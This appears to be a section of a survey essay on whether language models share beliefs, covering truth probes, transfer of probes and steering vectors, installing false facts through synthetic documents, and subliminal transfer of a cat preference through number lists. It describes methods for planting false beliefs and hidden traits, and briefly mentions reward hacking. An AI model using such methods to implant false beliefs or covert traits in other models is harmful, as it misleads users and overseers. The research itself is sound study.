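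| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, without "not" | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, with "not" | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, with "not" | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the first two rows would point along (1, 2) and get every negated statement wrong, while one trained on all four rows would point along (1, 0) and get all the statements right.

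*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this reversal in the early layers of a language model. Probes trained on simple statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onward, but from the fourth to the tenth layer they labeled true negated statements false and false ones true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both simple and negated statements. A researcher who compared two models at the wrong layer could therefore conclude that they disagreed about every negated statement.

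Other studies test whether one direction works across different kinds of task. Their probes mostly predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct, which may not be the same as whether the model takes a statement to be true. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on several tasks in each of three models. Probes for factual recall worked on one another's questions, but most other pairs of probes did not transfer, and the paper calls their directions nearly orthogonal. However, its cutoff for this was a cosine similarity of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always be much closer to a right angle, so some of the probes it calls nearly orthogonal may have had a good deal in common.

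*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a clearer failure. It measures a probe by the chance that it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a second test, HaluEval. New probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and their direction had a similarity of only 0.08 to the old one. Training a probe on several sets of questions at once raised scores on two other tests by 42 and 33 percentage points in Mistral-7B, but by at most about 5 points in the older GPT-2 models.

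There is fairly good evidence that plain factual statements share a common truth direction, at least in the middle layers, but much weaker evidence that a single direction covers every kind of question. If a model has several truth directions, uniformity holds only within certain subjects, and there may be no single "belief" feature to look for in another model.

### Carrying a direction into another model

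Finding a truth direction separately in each of two models shows that both carry information about truth in a readable form. We learn more about what the models share if the direction from one also works in the other.

A truth direction can transfer easily between closely related models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one on the language model Qwen3-32B, using Bürger and colleagues' method, and applied it unchanged in 15 models. The chance that a true statement scored higher than a false one was between 94 and 100 per cent. These models were related by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so they had inherited the coordinates in which the direction was defined. In a model trained from a different seed, the same list of numbers would generally give a direction unrelated to truth.

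Researchers can transfer a probe or a steering vector between unrelated models by recording both models' activations on the same ordinary texts and fitting a linear map from one space to the other. A probe reads a property from a model's activations, while adding a steering vector to the activations changes what the model does. For example, researchers could get a steering vector for French by subtracting a model's average activation on English prompts from its average on French ones.

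Probes and steering vectors have to be converted differently when they are moved from one model to another. Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A, but with the first multiplied by four. A probe that adds A's two numbers has weights (1, 1) in A, but needs weights (0.25, 1) in B to undo the multiplication. A steering vector that raises both of A's numbers by 1 is (1, 1) in A, but has to become (4, 1) in B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore converts a steering vector with the map from A to B, and a probe with the transpose of a separate map from B to A. If the map is a pure rotation, the two rules give the same result.

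*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes for eight classification tasks from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million. It also transferred steering vectors between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, which made the receiving model reply in another language without being prompted to. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights using vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion. It fitted the map between models from only the vectors each model uses to score possible next words, and the transferred vectors usually had effects similar to those of the receiving model's own vectors.

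Because researchers fit the map without using texts about the concept, this kind of transfer is stronger evidence than a stitch trained on the task itself. As a further safeguard, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on some concepts, tests it on others that share no word stem with them, and compares the results with those of a random direction and a scrambled rotation. But the Pythia, Gemma and Llama experiments each used models from a single family. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also points out that a successful transfer shows what a direction does in the receiving model, but not that the two representations are identical.

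These experiments transfer a feature from one model to another. Even a truth direction that worked in both models would show only that they mark truth in corresponding ways, not that they mark the same statements as true. To compare beliefs, we must give both models the same statement and see whether each marks it as true and acts on it. A failed transfer wouldn't rule out a shared belief either, since both models might mark the statement as true in ways the map can't translate.

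### One false fact, three routes

Ordinary training doesn't let us control how a model comes to believe something. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got round this by installing false facts in a model themselves. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used 24 such facts, from plausible news items to "egregious" falsehoods such as an inverse cube law of gravity, and installed each in Llama 3.3 70B by three routes:

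1. Prompting. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote 20 persuasive introductions stating the fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. The weights stayed the same.
2. Editing. A method called AlphaEdit changed selected weights so that the model linked "the optimal temperature for cake baking" to 450°F. The researchers broke each fact's background story into many single-sentence edits.
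3. Documents. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then tested how widely the model applied the fact by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. To see how firmly it held the fact, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

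| Route | Applies the fact in related tasks | Keeps it when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not |
| Editing | Rarely | Rarely |
| Documents | Usually | Usually, except for egregious facts |

Editing often installed one consequence of a fact without the others, somewhat like the surgeon's sentence about a brother in Cleveland. Documents worked better when they were varied. On direct questions, 40,000 paraphrases of one story did about as well as 40,000 different documents, but they did much worse on indirect questions. The false answers usually began to appear with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

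Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers installed six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it replies, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments). It changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases.

Training models on egregiously false facts gave mixed results. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as the error when asked to criticise a text. There is no clear answer to whether that model believes the law, and Stich's view that the answer depends on our purpose fits this case well.

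Slocum and colleagues also tested the models' internal representations with a truth probe trained on ordinary facts. It usually classified the installed fact as true and the real one as false, whether the fact was installed by prompting or by training on documents. In a harder test, they installed 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not installed. They trained each probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. These probes classified most of the installed falsehoods as false. The only exceptions were falsehoods installed through documents, namely all the invented events set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set shortly before.

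Probes may be able to detect an invented fact even if the model believes it. The invented documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording. Probes can also suggest that a model believes a claim it doesn't firmly hold. In the prompted models, the ordinary probe classed a claim as true even though the models would often abandon it under pressure, perhaps because the probe detected something like "true according to this prompt".

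The document method also worked across models. Slocum and colleagues installed six false facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion weights, and the larger models in each family accepted them at least as readily as the smaller ones. These models differ in design, training data and encoding, but they came to give the same false answers. This is the closest any result has come to showing that models can share a belief while encoding it differently, although most of the evidence is behavioural.

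### Belief or pretence?

A model that has learned to act as if it holds a belief might pass many of these tests. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on an online forum, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with the claim that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100 per cent on all four belief tests from an earlier study of the document method when a prompt told it to pretend the claim was true. It scored about the same when the prompt also warned it that it had learned something false.

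Slocum and colleagues ran a similar check and got a different result. Their pretending model also did well on direct questions, but it did poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, while the model trained on documents still did well. The wording of the challenge may explain the difference, since Slocum and colleagues' standard version asks the model what it "actually" believes. If so, a test for belief has to make clear that the model should stop pretending, and we can't be sure that it will.

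The forum post therefore tried a test in which playing along would do harm. It trained a model on documents claiming that bleach is a good sports drink, then asked it questions as a user about to drink some. The model mostly didn't recommend it, and neither did models that were only prompted. The document method may produce something less than belief. But the author mainly suspected that the training had been too short, and a commenter suggested that the documents had stated the claim inconsistently.

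Newer work also finds limits to instilling beliefs with documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents with the matching fact in a marked part of the prompt, to teach it to treat facts placed there as true. This worked better than plain prompting, but the model still backed down when a user pushed back over several turns. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used documents to instil a belief about reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), but the belief did not stop later training on reward hacking from causing wider misbehaviour.

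Installing one fact can also disturb others. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports how strongly models marked unrelated statements as true. In a model with 8 billion weights, the average for true statements was 0.90 before training, 0.83 after training on documents about cakes, and 0.70 after training on documents about false mathematics. Any narrow fine-tuning might have this effect, but we would also expect it if facts overlap in storage. It counts against strict propositional modularity, on which a model can gain or lose one belief without changing others.

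Four routes led to the same belief in Dennett's Trafalgar Square example, but the three routes in Llama often produced different results. Dennett's own definition of belief explains why we shouldn't say that all three versions of the model share a belief. Someone who assumed the prompted model believed in hot ovens would correctly predict its recipes but wrongly predict that it would defend them. Someone who assumed it was going along with the prompt would predict both correctly. The results therefore show that matching answers to a few direct questions are poor evidence of a shared belief, not that the route itself matters.

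### A liking for cats, hidden in numbers

A language model can pass a preference to another model through data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the set-up described by *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes then names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model, but not between models with independent starting weights.

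They attributed it to the shared starting point. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its output on number lists is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. The teacher has acquired a liking for cats, so its a is 1 and its output on numbers is 1. A student that starts at 0 and learns to give the same output will raise both weights equally, to 0.5 each, and so acquire half the teacher's liking. A student from another model family, whose liking for cats is a − b, will learn the same numbers by the same steps, but its liking will stay at 0.

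A later paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect doesn't require LoRA. It also found that teacher and student need not share their starting weights, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested. They can also differ in size, design, and the order or content of their training data, though transfer between different models could work better in one direction than the other.

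*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that a student model picks up its teacher's trait by learning to imitate a steering vector for that trait. Traits that the researchers couldn't produce by steering, such as a liking for raccoons or giraffes, didn't pass to the student either. A model's steering vector also predicted that model's own numbers better than numbers written by another model. The researchers conclude that part of the vector is specific to each model, and that the hidden transfer relies on this part.

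A liking for cats is closer to a desire than a belief, so these experiments don't show directly how beliefs spread, but they do show that two models can learn different attitudes from the same text because they encode things differently. Llama, Gemma and Qwen can all learn an explicit claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, from the meaning of the words. A list of numbers has no such meaning, so what a model learns about cats from it depends much more on which model's weights produced it.
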